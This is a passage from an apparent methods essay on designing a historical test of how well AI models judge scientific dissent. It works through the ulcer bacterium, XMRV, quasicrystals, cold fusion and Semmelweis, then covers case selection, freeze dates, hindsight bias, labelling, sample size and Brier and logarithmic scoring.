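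Critics replied that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, perhaps by acting on the stomach's mucous layer. Bismuth also darkens stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were on. More trials with bismuth would have had the same two flaws. In 1993 an Austrian team tested antibiotics without bismuth. Ulcers recurred in about 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug, and in fewer than 10% of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994 a consensus panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection, making that a reasonable date for the end of the dispute. A few critics held out because nobody had satisfied Koch's last condition for ulcers. Thagard answers that doctors had long accepted microbes as the causes of typhoid and leprosy without meeting that condition.

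### Did doctors ignore Marshall?

The popular story is that a stubborn profession laughed at Marshall and refused to consider his evidence. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) uses it as a standard example of science treating mavericks unkindly, and presumes that patients would have had better treatments sooner if doctors had listened. Marshall did meet some ridicule. In 1983 an Australian conference accepted 59 of 67 submissions and rejected his. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, heard him speak that year and thought he was a madman.

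Atwood has long argued that acceptance kept pace with the trials. He thinks discoveries like this one have to wait for the right tools, in this case a safe way to take samples from a living stomach and a way to grow a microbe that is hard to culture. The dates mostly support him. Bacteriologists accepted the new species quickly, because anyone could stain and grow it. Blaser became one of the leading researchers on it, as did David Forman, a cancer researcher who had called the idea totally crazy but thought it worth disproving. The American panel met about a year after the trial without bismuth.

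Still, Marshall and his colleagues published their trial in 1988, and from then on a good judge would have considered the bacterium the more likely explanation. Official approval took another six years, which is a long time for a safe and cheap cure. The profession did test Marshall's idea, but it was a few years slow to act on the results.

John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, fits the popular story better. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. He could not show a microbe that caused ulcers, and he had no proper records of outcomes. In 1967 he proposed a trial in which 50 patients would get his pill and 50 the usual treatment, but the authorities refused. The Athens medical association fined him the next year. Atwood admits that a doctor reading Lykoudis's evidence at the time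 could hardly have told him from a quack. A good judge given a 1967 dossier would therefore assign a low probability to the true claim that antibiotics can treat ulcers, but would also say that someone should run the trial.

### A virus in the blood

Chronic fatigue syndrome is a disabling illness of unknown cause. In October 2009 Lombardi (2009), in *Detection of an Infectious Retrovirus, XMRV, in Blood Cells of Patients*, reported with twelve colleagues that 68 of 101 patients had DNA from XMRV, a relative of viruses that cause leukaemia in mice. Only 8 of 218 healthy people had it. The odds of carrying the virus were therefore

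(68/33) / (8/210) ≈ 54

times as high for patients. The team also found viral proteins in samples from 19 of 30 patients and in none from 16 healthy people. Plasma from 10 of 12 patients infected cells in a dish, while plasma from 12 healthy donors did not.

This evidence looked far better than what Marshall and Warren had in 1984. The claim was also respectable, because *Science* published it, several of the researchers worked at the US National Cancer Institute, and other retroviruses were already known to damage nerves and immune cells. XMRV wasn't yet a dissenting claim in 2009, so a freeze date in that year wouldn't fit the definition. The end of 2010 is more interesting, because many replications had failed by then and nobody had yet explained why. A tester would need to show that most virologists had already turned against the claim at that point, as they plainly had by the middle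 of 2011.

The probability of getting such a lopsided result by luck was about 1 in 10³⁴, but that rules out only luck. If there was a one in ten chance that contamination had affected the patients' samples more than the others, the likelihood ratio for a real infection could not be much above 10, just as a possible flaw in the method limited the strength of Wegener's longitude evidence.

Lombardi and colleagues considered contamination but argued against it because their sequences resembled XMRV from prostate cancer patients, not the viruses common in laboratory mice. This was a good argument against contamination by mouse DNA, but it did little to rule out contamination by XMRV itself. A careful reader in 2009 could have noticed that two complete viral genomes from their patients each differed from the prostate strain by only 6 of some 8,000 letters. Retroviruses mutate as they spread,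 so Hohn and Bannert (2011), in *Origin of XMRV and its Demise as a Human Pathogen*, count this similarity as evidence against a real infection.

The first failure came within three months, when *Failure to Detect the Novel Retrovirus XMRV in Chronic Fatigue Syndrome* (Erlwein, Kaye and colleagues, 2010) reported no XMRV in British patients. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and two other laboratories tested 51 patients and 56 healthy people without knowing which were which, and reported no confirmed case in *Absence of evidence of Xenotropic Murine Leukemia Virus-related virus infection*. Defenders of the original study said that the other laboratories had used different methods or the wrong patients. This objection affects how much the failures count as evidence. Suppose a laboratory has a one in five chance of missing a virus that is present. Four independent failures would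 then be 625 times as probable without the virus as with it. If all four laboratories missed it for the same reason, the failures would be only 5 times as probable.

The most important studies therefore removed the excuse. Konstance Knox and colleagues retested 61 patients, 43 of whom had earlier tested positive, and found no XMRV. Nineteen of these patients had given duplicate blood samples, drawn on the same day by the same person. A commercial laboratory found XMRV in 10 of the 19, and Knox's team found it in none. Another group found that XMRV arose in the 1990s, when two mouse viruses combined while researchers were growing a human prostate tumour in a series of mice. The group put the chance of the same combination arising again at about 1 in a trillion, so every known copy of XMRV came from that one laboratory accident.

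Nine laboratories, including those that had first reported the link, then tested coded samples from 15 people with earlier positive results and 15 healthy donors. According to MassCFIDS's *XMRV not found in blood working group study*, seven found no virus in any sample. The other two found it about as often in samples from the healthy donors as in the rest. In September 2011 one of the original laboratories withdrew its part of the 2009 paper after finding that XMRV DNA had contaminated its samples, Science News reported. The editors of *Science* retracted the rest that December without the agreement of all the authors. Scientific American's *Journal Retracts Paper that Linked Chronic Fatigue Syndrome to Retrovirus* lists poor quality control and omitted information among the reasons.

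The last study was a model of how to end a dispute because the scientists who had made the claim took part. In *A multicenter blinded analysis indicates no association*, Alter, Mikovits, Switzer and colleagues (2012) tested 147 patients and 146 healthy people and found the virus in none of them. If 3.7% of healthy people carried it, as the 2009 paper had reported, the chance of finding none in 146 would be about 0.4%. An antibody test reacted to samples from nine patients and nine healthy people, according to Bionity's *Chronic fatigue syndrome is not linked to suspect viruses*. If a tester included only the nine patients in a dossier, the claim would still look plausible.

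### Crystals that never repeat

In the textbooks of 1982, a crystal was a solid whose atoms form a pattern that repeats at regular intervals. Such a pattern can't have fivefold symmetry, and the proof is short. Take a rotation that leaves a repeating lattice looking the same, and write it as a matrix using the lattice's own axes. Every entry must be a whole number, so the sum of the diagonal must be one as well. For a turn through an angle θ that sum is

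1 + 2 cos θ

A quarter turn gives 1 and a sixth of a turn gives 2. A fifth of a turn gives 1.618, which isn't a whole number.

In April 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist visiting the US National Bureau of Standards, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. The electrons produced sharp spots with tenfold symmetry, which the same proof rules out. The sharpness meant that the atoms were ordered over long distances, and nearly everyone assumed that such order required repetition. By Shechtman's account, the head of his group handed him a textbook and later asked him to leave. A journal rejected his first paper. He published the result in November 1984 with Ilan Blech, Denis Gratias and John Cahn.

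The test item's claim is that the alloy is ordered but has no repeating pattern, and its freeze date is that month. The proof was sound, so a judge had to find the assumption that didn't hold, and the work needed to find it was already published. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had devised orderly tilings of the plane that never repeat. In 1982 the crystallographer Alan Mackay had shown that a pattern of points based on one of these tilings produces sharp spots with tenfold symmetry. A judge with both facts in the dossier should have taken Shechtman seriously.

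Expert opinion is harder to establish. Few experts knew of the result before publication, and many physicists accepted it soon afterwards, when other laboratories made the alloy and saw the same diffraction spots. The claim that most experts rejected quasicrystals relies on the textbooks and on crystallographers who wanted X-ray evidence. By 1987 groups in France and Japan had grown grains large enough to provide it. The International Union of Crystallography rewrote its definition of a crystal in 1992, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

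Linus Pauling never accepted this. He had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the chemical bond and was probably the most famous chemist alive. In 1985 he argued in *Nature* that the alloy consisted of *twins*, ordinary cubic crystals that grow together at fixed angles and so appear to have a forbidden symmetry. Twinning was a sensible first suspicion. Shechtman had suspected it too, but he found no twins when he looked under the microscope.

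Pauling's theory then became steadily harder to refute. The spots from a quasicrystal have spacings in the golden ratio, 1.618…, which no fraction equals. In a repeating crystal the ratio must be a fraction, but a large enough repeating unit can bring it close to the golden ratio. The fraction 8/5 is off by about 1.1%, 13/8 by 0.4% and 21/13 by less than 0.2%. Pauling proposed a unit of more than a thousand atoms and later replaced it with one of 820. Because he could choose the unit to fit the spots, a good fit was only weak evidence for his theory. Better samples gave sharper spots in the positions that a quasicrystal required, and nobody found the twinned crystals that Pauling's theory predicted.

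He died in 1994 without changing his mind. His claim is a useful extra test item, with a freeze date of about 1988, because by then this eminent scientist was the dissenter, and he was wrong. A judge who trusts famous names will rate the claim too highly, and so will a contrarian.

### Fusion in a jar

On 23 March 1989, two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, so that the deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode. They said the cell gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. A test item should use the claim that fusion in such cells produces heat on the scale of watts. The end of May 1989 is a suitable freeze date, since most physicists had turned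 against the claim by then.

The main objection was that if fusion had produced the heat, the radiation should have killed the experimenters. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they release a neutron about half the time, and the average energy released is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which should release more than 800 billion neutrons. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands a second. They concluded that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process. John Huizenga, a nuclear chemist, later said that this process needed three miracles. The nuclei had to overcome their mutual repulsion, they had to stop producing neutrons in the usual proportion, and any radiation that replaced the neutrons had to disappear.

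Many laboratories tried to repeat the experiment. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector had been responding to heat. Groups at Caltech, MIT and the Harwell laboratory in Britain found nothing, but some others, including groups at Texas A&M and Stanford, reported extra heat. In November 1989 a panel that Huizenga co-chaired for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful energy source. It opposed a special research programme but favoured modest support for well-designed experiments.

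The department had eighteen reviewers look again in 2004. They were about evenly split on whether the extra heat was real. Two-thirds found the evidence for nuclear reactions unconvincing, and only one found it fully convincing. If a dossier recorded only that experts had rejected cold fusion a second time, readers would not learn that the reviewers were more divided over the heat than over nuclear reactions.

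In 2019 a team of about thirty researchers, whom Google had funded since 2015, reported in *Nature* that it had searched for cold fusion and found no sign of it. The team had built better instruments for measuring heat, but it had struggled to pack as much deuterium into the palladium as believers say the effect needs, so it could not completely rule out cold fusion.

### Price's reputation trap

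Price thinks that scientists have not judged cold fusion on the evidence since 1989. They usually ignore new positive results because the early replications failed, but he argues that a failed replication is only provisional and that good later results ought to reopen the question. Theory doesn't settle it either, since the physicists he asked called cold fusion very unlikely but not impossible. He thinks people stay away because anyone who looks at the subject with an open mind risks becoming disreputable too, which he calls a *reputation trap*. Scientists dismiss the new results because they "know" from the old failures that cold fusion is pseudoscience.

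He also argues that looking into cold fusion and finding nothing would waste a little time and money, whereas missing a clean source of energy would be a disaster. *New Scientist* disagreed in a 2016 editorial, saying that there was still no compelling reason to think cold fusion would work and that private investors could take the risk. Price replied that lacking a compelling reason to think it will work is very different from having a compelling reason to think it won't.

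The argument about costs may be right, but it only bears on whether to investigate. A one per cent chance of cheap energy could justify a research programme without making the claim any more likely to be true. Following a wrong lead can also do harm. Some patients with chronic fatigue syndrome took antiretroviral drugs because of the claim about XMRV.

The trap does affect credence. If experts reject a claim because their colleagues would shun them for accepting it, their rejection carries little information. But reputation also affects who stays in the field. Suppose a hundred laboratories look for an effect that doesn't exist and five get a positive result by mistake. The other ninety-five go back to their previous work, while the five carry on and hold conferences. Thirty years of positive reports from such a group are weaker evidence than they seem. The first failures also came before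 the subject had a bad reputation, when a positive result would have made a physicist's career.

Price's own record shows how hard the judgment is. In 2011 he and a physicist friend bet a dinner on two unlikely claims, that neutrinos had travelled faster than light and that Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer, had built a working cold fusion reactor. The friend chose the neutrinos because respectable scientists had reported them, while Price chose Rossi because his claim conflicted less with known physics. The neutrino result turned out to come from a badly connected optical cable. By 2015 Price was hopeful about Rossi, citing two tests by Swedish and Italian physicists, reported replications in Russia and China, a US patent and a large trial plant in Florida. He expected cold fusion to become mainstream soon. Rossi's backers then refused to pay him, and he sued them and settled. After reading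 what came out in the case and watching a demonstration in Stockholm, Price had little confidence left in the device. Much of the evidence he had cited in 2015 depended on Rossi's equipment or instructions, so it was less independent than it looked.

### What separated the true claims from the false ones

| Feature | Ulcer bacterium | XMRV | Quasicrystals | Cold fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other laboratories found the same | yes | no | yes, quickly | a minority |
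| Effect under better controls | held up | vanished | grew clearer | shrank or vanished |
| Experimenters could turn it on or off | yes, with antibiotics | no | yes, with the right alloy | not dependably |
| Eminent early backers | no | yes | a few | yes |
| Ridicule | yes | little at first | yes | yes |
| Plausible mechanism at first | no | yes | partly | no |

The first three rows separate the winners from the losers, unlike the last three. Eminence and a plausible mechanism favoured XMRV over the ulcer bacterium. That doesn't mean eminence is a bad sign in general, because these disputes are well known partly for embarrassing the people who got them wrong.

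Early failures to replicate mean little by themselves. Warren and Marshall's laboratory failed more than thirty times to grow their bacterium because the staff threw the plates away after two days. It finally grew when a plate sat in the incubator over a five-day Easter holiday, and after that other laboratories could grow it too. No similar discovery made cold fusion reproducible. An Italian team that had reported bursts of neutrons bought one of the best detectors in the world and installed it under a mountain, where almost no stray neutrons could reach it. According to an essay by the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, which Price quotes, the bursts still came only occasionally, and the team had no reliable way to produce them.

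A missing mechanism is easy to confuse with a conflict with the data. Nobody knew how a bacterium could survive in stomach acid until researchers found that it makes ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. Cold fusion also lacked a known mechanism, but it contradicted decades of measurements of what deuterium nuclei release when they fuse. A reader quoted by Science-Based Medicine rightly says that an idea is implausible if it disagrees with earlier data, not merely with earlier explanations. The distinction can be blurry, as Atwood points out, because the success of acid-reducing drugs was data too.

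The useful features also took years to appear. At the end of 1984 nobody had completed a controlled trial of killing the ulcer bacterium, and in October 2009 nobody had yet looked for XMRV in patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and failed to find it. A judge who had read only the two original papers would probably have thought the XMRV claim more likely to be true, with good reason.

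## Choosing the cases, fixing the evidence and labelling the outcomes

All the disputes in the last two sections are famous, and anyone who picks them already knows how they ended. That does no harm in a worked example, but it would distort the score in a dataset, because a dispute's fame depends partly on its outcome.

### Which disputes people remember

Quartz's list of twenty discoveries that scientists first rejected leaves out the rejected ideas that turned out to be wrong, though its writer concedes that these are far more common. Shiffrin, Börner and Stigler (2017), in *Scientific progress despite irreproducibility*, point out that historians also select their cases, studying the great successes and the spectacular failures and passing over the majority of papers, which were neither. They know of no study that has checked whether the ignored papers of earlier periods were valid.

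Choosing cases from history books can make dissenters seem right far more often than they were. Suppose a field produced 1,000 dissenting claims in a century, of which 50 were right. Historians remember 40 of those 50, because each makes a good story, but only 19 of the 950 that were wrong. A tester who works from the history books will find 59 claims, of which 68% were right, compared with 5% of all the claims the field produced.

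Adding more failed claims corrects the proportion, but the failed claims that people remember are unusual too. XMRV is well known because it looked so convincing at first. Other failures were much easier to see through. Shiffrin and colleagues describe one, the nineteenth-century belief that cannon fire brings rain. Its supporters filled a book with accounts from Civil War officers who remembered rain after a battle, but asked nobody about battles followed by dry weather. Congress paid for a trial in Texas, and the cannons failed to bring rain reliably. A judge who could dismiss that claim might still have believed the one about XMRV, so a test needs both kinds of failure.

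### How often dissent proves right

No census of dissenting claims exists, so the nearest measurements come from *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, the astronomy study that compared generated research questions with later papers. One program picked 125 results at random from papers published up to 2020 and generated a question about whether each would hold up. By 2026, later work had refuted none of the results, which is consistent with a true refutation rate of up to about 3%. Another program did the same for 125 highly cited results, and astronomers had overturned four of them. A third searched for pairs of papers that already contradicted each other, for instance over whether a planet's atmosphere contained a certain molecule, and a language model turned each contradiction into a question. Later work refuted the premise of 13% of those questions.

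Someone who doubted a random result would therefore almost never have been proved right within those six years. The chance would have been about one in thirty for someone who doubted a famous result, and about one in eight for someone who took up a contradiction already in print. These figures cover one field, a language model assigned the labels, and "not refuted" often means only that nobody checked. Human dissenters may also do better than a program that doubts results at random, since they usually have a reason.

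The figure for famous results is probably too high, because the program used citation counts from after 2020, and a result that is publicly discredited gains citations in the process. A tester who used today's citation counts to find important old disputes would make the same mistake.

### Sampling from a defined source

The alternative to hand-picking cases is to fix a source first and then take what it contains. Igoe and colleagues could do this for EDB-Bio, without deciding which hypotheses were interesting, because the hypotheses came from three databases of measurements. In one of them, a drug counts as raising a gene's activity if the activity rises by more than about 41% and the change is statistically significant.

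A tester could build a small database of disputes on the same principle, using the 1920 to 1929 issues of a geology journal. Two readers would go through every issue and list each paper whose author admits to contradicting the accepted view, or which drew a published rebuttal within three years. They would then check how contemporaries received each claim and keep the ones that most experts rejected. Once the list is final, someone else would look up how each dispute ended. The list would probably include continental drift, along with many claims about particular mountains and glaciers that no popular history mentions. A model is less likely to have memorized how those turned out.

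If one claim in twenty is right, the tester has to label 400 claims to find 20 right ones. Writing dossiers takes more work than labelling, but the tester can write them for just the 20 right claims and 20 wrong ones drawn at random from the other 380. Each wrong claim in the sample then stands for 19 of the 380, so the tester can still work out what the results imply for the whole list. Epidemiologists do much the same when they compare every patient who has a rare disease with a sample of people who don't.

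A journal also leaves out the papers its editors rejected. One journal rejected Shechtman's first paper on quasicrystals, and a conference rejected Marshall's on ulcers. But a claim that was never published rarely leaves enough evidence for a dossier, so this omission seems acceptable. The main score should come from sampled cases, and the famous pairs are better kept for demonstrations.

### The freeze date and the documents

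The freeze date should come from a rule that does not depend on the outcome. Freezing each dossier in the year before the field accepted the claim would fail this test, because vindicated claims would get the strongest evidence they had before acceptance, while refuted claims have no such year. The hand-picked dates for ulcers and XMRV have a milder version of this fault. The ulcer dossier stops at the end of the year in which Marshall and Warren published their main study, but the XMRV dossier runs a year longer and so includes the failed replications. A better rule would freeze every dossier on the first 31 December when published opinion ran at least two to one against the claim.

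*Historical Backtesting* has useful rules for limiting evidence to sources up to a cutoff date. The tester records the search terms and the period so that others can rebuild the collection, and a program rejects any later source. Once an item is frozen, nobody edits it, because the wording would drift towards what the tester has since learned. Any correction goes into a new version.

It can be hard to establish what people could have read by a given date. In Vienna in 1847, Semmelweis had doctors wash their hands in chlorine solution to prevent childbed fever, a deadly infection on his maternity ward. A colleague published the first results late that year. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) report in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that 3.04% of the women had died in the seven months with washing. Semmelweis's superior, Johann Klein, compared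 this with 5.6% in the five months before and put the difference down to natural variation. In 1848 the rate fell to 1.27%. Lynøe and colleagues write that nobody published this figure until 1861, but Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician in Strasbourg, had printed it in 1849. Anyone who relied on their account alone would leave the 1.27% figure out of a dossier for 1849.

The 5.6% probably came from a slip in Semmelweis's table, which gives 912 births for February 1847 when the neighbouring months had about 300. With 312 births, the rate for the five months becomes 7.8%. The dossier should reproduce what people could read at the time, including the mistakes, because correcting them would give the model better evidence than Klein had.

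The evidence for each case should also present both sides in their own words, because a reader who saw only one side would get a very different idea of the dispute. On puerperal fever, for example, Professor Levy in Copenhagen replied that the traces under a doctor's fingernails were too small to kill anyone, and that the figures were a fluctuation. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, an unsigned journal notice from January 1852, found "overwhelming testimony" that attendants carried the disease from patient to patient.

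### What contemporaries thought

The notice also shows why a tester should measure expert opinion instead of assuming it. The count of those for and against drift at the 1926 symposium is a crude measurement. It would be better to collect every textbook and review article on the subject from the five years before the freeze date and have two readers mark each as for, against, undecided or silent.

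Language models could do much of this reading. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) reports an attempt to do so for high-temperature superconductivity, the unexplained ability of some materials to carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Support for the rival explanations differed between families of materials and shifted with new discoveries, so a statement that "most experts rejected the claim" needs a date and an exact claim. The researchers warn that counting support this way can reproduce the biases and gaps of the literature, and they did not fully agree on how to read it.

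### A compiler who knows the ending

A compiler can follow all these rules and still bias the dossier through the choice of passages. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff studied how knowing an outcome affects judgment, in experiments that *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some read only the passage, while others read an extra sentence that gave one of the four as the real outcome, usually falsely. In all 24 comparisons, across six versions of the experiment, students who had read an outcome thought it more probable than the others did. On average, reading an outcome raised its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points, roughly doubling the odds. In one comparison, the estimated probability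 of a British victory was 34% among students who read only the passage and 57% among those who had read that the British won.

Another of Fischhoff's results matters more for a compiler. The students also rated, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome. Students who knew no outcome gave a rating of 4.3 to the fact that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who had read that the British won rated it 5.8, and those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. A compiler who also gives more weight to facts that fit the known outcome will put Molengraaff's remark about the Atlantic ridge into the 1926 dossier on drift and leave out equally good speculations that led nowhere.

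Telling the students to disregard the outcome barely helped. The average rise was still 9.2 points when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and 8.7 points when he asked them to guess how students who hadn't been told it had answered.

Later research makes the effect look smaller and less certain. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists a successful replication in 2021 with 890 people and failed ones in 2024 and 2025. People can also correct themselves to some extent. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants gave the actual outcome a probability of 59% with hindsight, and 49% when asked to answer as if they didn't know it. These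 results are only mildly reassuring, because the participants were stating a probability, while someone who compiles a dossier on drift has known the answer since school and makes hundreds of small choices that nobody checks.

The best remedy is a compiler who doesn't know the outcome. Such a person would be hard to find for continental drift, but a chemist could compile a dossier on a forgotten argument about glaciers. Rules can also replace many of the compiler's choices. For example, the compiler can include every paper from before the freeze date that cites the original claim, and copy the abstracts and conclusions whole. If there are too many papers, a random draw is safer than an expert's selection. Fischhoff's use of false outcomes suggests another method, which apparently hasn't been tried for this purpose. The tester tells one compiler that the claim was accepted and another that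 it was rejected, then includes everything that either of them picks.

The tester can also check whether the wording of the finished dossiers gives away who won. Writing "Wegener noted" in one dossier and "Carey insisted" in another could be enough. For this check, the tester removes the results and arguments, since readers may well use them to beat chance legitimately, and asks readers who don't know the disputes to guess the winners from the headings and the compiler's linking sentences. If half of 40 dossiers are about vindicated claims, readers who guess blindly will get 26 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high suggests that the wording gives the outcome away.

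### Semmelweis as several claims

Semmelweis changed what he proposed between 1847 and 1850, and he never proposed germ theory, although the Quartz article credits him with it. A tester therefore has to split his story into separate claims and label each one.

The Vienna hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and students, who also dissected corpses, worked in the first, and midwives worked in the second. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* gives a death rate of around 3 to 4% for the second clinic at a time when the first was far deadlier. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* (Stang, Standl and Poole, 2022) recalculates the first clinic's figures from Semmelweis's own tables.

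| Period | Deaths / women admitted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846, no washing | 2,117 / 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847, no washing | 75 / 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847, no washing | 57 / 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847, washing began mid-month | 36 / 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849, washing | 122 / 6,189 | 2.0% |

In 1848, the one full calendar year of washing, both clinics had a rate of 1.3%.

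The second row was a problem for Semmelweis, because deaths had fallen by more than half before anyone began washing their hands. He explained that another doctor, Breit, had replaced him that winter, and that Breit and his students rarely took part in autopsies. Semmelweis, who dissected regularly, came back on 20 March, and deaths rose sharply in April. Stang and colleagues compare this to stopping a drug and starting it again. The explanation fits well, but a critic in 1847 could fairly reply that the death rate had always varied widely. In 1841 alone, the monthly rate ranged from 0.74% to 22.55%. Klein's appeal to natural variation was therefore reasonable in December 1847. It was much less reasonable a year later, because the low rates had lasted for nineteen months.

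The figures have other flaws, but none could explain the fall in the death rate. Before the washing began, the first clinic sometimes sent its sick women to other wards, which hid some of its deaths. Semmelweis wrote that these transfers then stopped, so the real improvement was larger than the recorded one. Stang and colleagues calculate that for the 1848 rate to have matched that of 1846, the clinic would have had to hide 360 deaths in 1848, eight times the number it recorded. The comparison between the clinics is further from a randomised trial than Lynøe and colleagues suggest. They call it nearly one because the day of the week decided where a woman went, but Viennese women knew the first clinic's reputation, and the healthier ones probably found it easier to avoid its days. This weakens the comparison between the clinics more than the comparison of the first clinic before and after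 the washing began.

| Claim | Date | Opinion at the time | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washing hands in chlorine greatly reduces deaths in the first clinic | 1847 | divided | vindicated |
| Matter from corpses, carried on doctors' hands, caused most of the extra deaths there | 1847 | mostly against | vindicated in substance |
| Decaying animal matter causes every case of childbed fever | 1850 | mostly against | refuted as stated |

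Most of the heads of European maternity clinics who replied to the first results were unconvinced. Yet Lynøe and colleagues write that many doctors who rejected the theory adopted the washing, and that British doctors, who thought the disease was contagious, already practised it. Popular accounts celebrate the claim that washing saves lives, but that claim might not count as dissenting.

*Ignaz Semmelweis, Carl Mayrhofer, and the rise of germ theory* reports that the first announcements of Semmelweis's work did not suggest the third claim, that every case has a single cause. He seems to have first made it in a lecture on 15 May 1850, so a dossier frozen in 1848 can't include a question about it. The claim was also incomplete, because bacteria cause the disease and can come from a healthy person as well as from anything decaying. *Antiseptics leave the Clinic* reports that almost thirty years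 after Semmelweis first proposed his theory, leading experts still disagreed about both his single cause and the thirty unrelated causes, including chills and a wrong diet, that his opponent Carl Braun had listed.

A label should apply to the claim, not to the person who made it. *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2022) argues that Semmelweis was not the excellent reasoner philosophers have taken him for. That may be true, but the death rates don't depend on how well he reasoned.

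### Claims that are partly right, open or reopened

The Quartz list counts Freud as vindicated because much mental processing is unconscious, but it also says research has not validated the id, the ego or the Oedipus complex. The tester can separate out the claim about unconscious processes, if most experts did reject it, and label the others individually. Some claims will still have no clear answer however finely they are split, and the tester should drop those.

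Open claims should stay out of the score too. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (Szocik and Loeb, 2026) describes the nature of 'Oumuamua, an object that passed through the solar system in 2017, as unresolved and contested. Loeb has long argued that scientists should not rule out an artificial origin, and most astronomers doubt it, but it would not yet be fair to label the claim true or false. Defenders of a false claim can often argue that it is still open because nobody has tried the right conditions, as some defenders of cold fusion do. If most open claims are false, leaving them out makes dissent look more successful than it is, so the tester should publish how many were dropped.

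A settled dispute can also reopen. Einstein added a cosmological constant to his equations so that they would allow a static universe, and abandoned it when astronomers found that the universe expands. A tester in 1990 might well have labelled the constant refuted. In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is speeding up, and the constant returned as the simplest explanation. Each label therefore needs a date, and the tester should withdraw an item if its dispute reopens.

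Two people should also label each claim separately, and the tester should discard any claims on which they disagree. In *Historical Backtesting*, two human annotators read the same 90 items and decided whether later papers had answered each question. Their agreement was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two leading language models agreed with each other at 0.60, so a tester who had compared only models would have thought the labels far more reliable than they were. Labels such as "partially addressed" are vaguer than "vindicated", and famous disputes should be easier to label, though obscure ones may not be.

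### The objection that labels are only today's consensus

In the best cases, the label "vindicated" rests on more than agreement among present-day experts, since antibiotics cure ulcers and satellites can measure the continents moving. Without such evidence, a sceptic can object that the test rewards models for following the consensus of 2026 instead of that of 1926. The tester can insist on a result of this kind, preferably one that opponents at the time would have accepted as decisive.

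Some labels will still be wrong. If 5% are wrong at random, a judge who is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 77% of the time, which hardly matters. Systematic errors are worse. If a field wrongly rejects a true claim and then stops studying it, as Price suspects has happened with cold fusion, the claim goes into the dataset as refuted, and any model that shares the field's mistake gets credit for it. Leaving out claims that scientists stopped investigating before anyone had run a good test can reduce this danger but can't remove it.

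### What a score from forty cases is worth

Suppose a tester has 40 cases, half of them vindicated, and a model judges 28 correctly, or 70%. Someone flipping a coin would do as well less than one time in a hundred. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true accuracies compatible with the result, runs from 53% to 83%. A second model that judges 32 correctly may be no better than the first. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracies of 70% and 80%, a tester would need about 290 cases per model, or probably fewer if both models judged the same cases.

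*Historical Backtesting* shows how small samples can mislead. It measured the share of each system's questions that later astronomers had taken up. With ten questions per system, all the systems except the random one scored at least 90%, so the measure seemed useless for telling those systems apart. With 125 questions per system, the one that worked from highly cited papers scored 87% and the plain language model scored 96%.

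The interval for 40 cases also assumes that they are independent, which cases from one field are not. A model that understands geology will tend to do well on all the geological items, and one discovery can settle several disputes at once, as seafloor spreading did for fixed continents and land bridges. Splitting a story has the same drawback, because Semmelweis's three claims share one set of tables. The formula for dependent experts applies here too. If 40 cases come from four fields, ten from each, and results within a field have a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), the cases are worth

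40 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 14

independent ones. The interval around 70% then runs from roughly 46% to 94%, so the model might only be guessing. To calculate such an interval from real data, the tester can repeatedly redraw whole fields at random and see how much the score varies.

At the same correlation, 40 cases from a single geology journal are equivalent to fewer than five independent cases as a test of general scientific judgment, though they may still be a good test of judgment about geology. Two cases from each of twenty journals in different fields are equivalent to about 33 independent cases.

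## Scoring a model's probabilities

If a tester only counts right and wrong verdicts, a model that gives continental drift a 51% probability gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. A *scoring rule* distinguishes them by using the stated probability and the eventual outcome to calculate a penalty, which the tester averages over all the claims.

### Why honest answers score best

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. If *p* is the judge's credence and *y* is 1 for a vindicated claim and 0 for a refuted one, then

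Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

A perfect judge scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The *logarithmic score* depends only on the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened:

logarithmic score = average of −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Lower is better here too, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.69.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give both as examples of *strictly proper* rules, under which a judge expects the lowest penalty only by stating her real credence. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. Suppose she believes that a claim has a 30% chance of being true, and states some number *r*. Her expected penalty is

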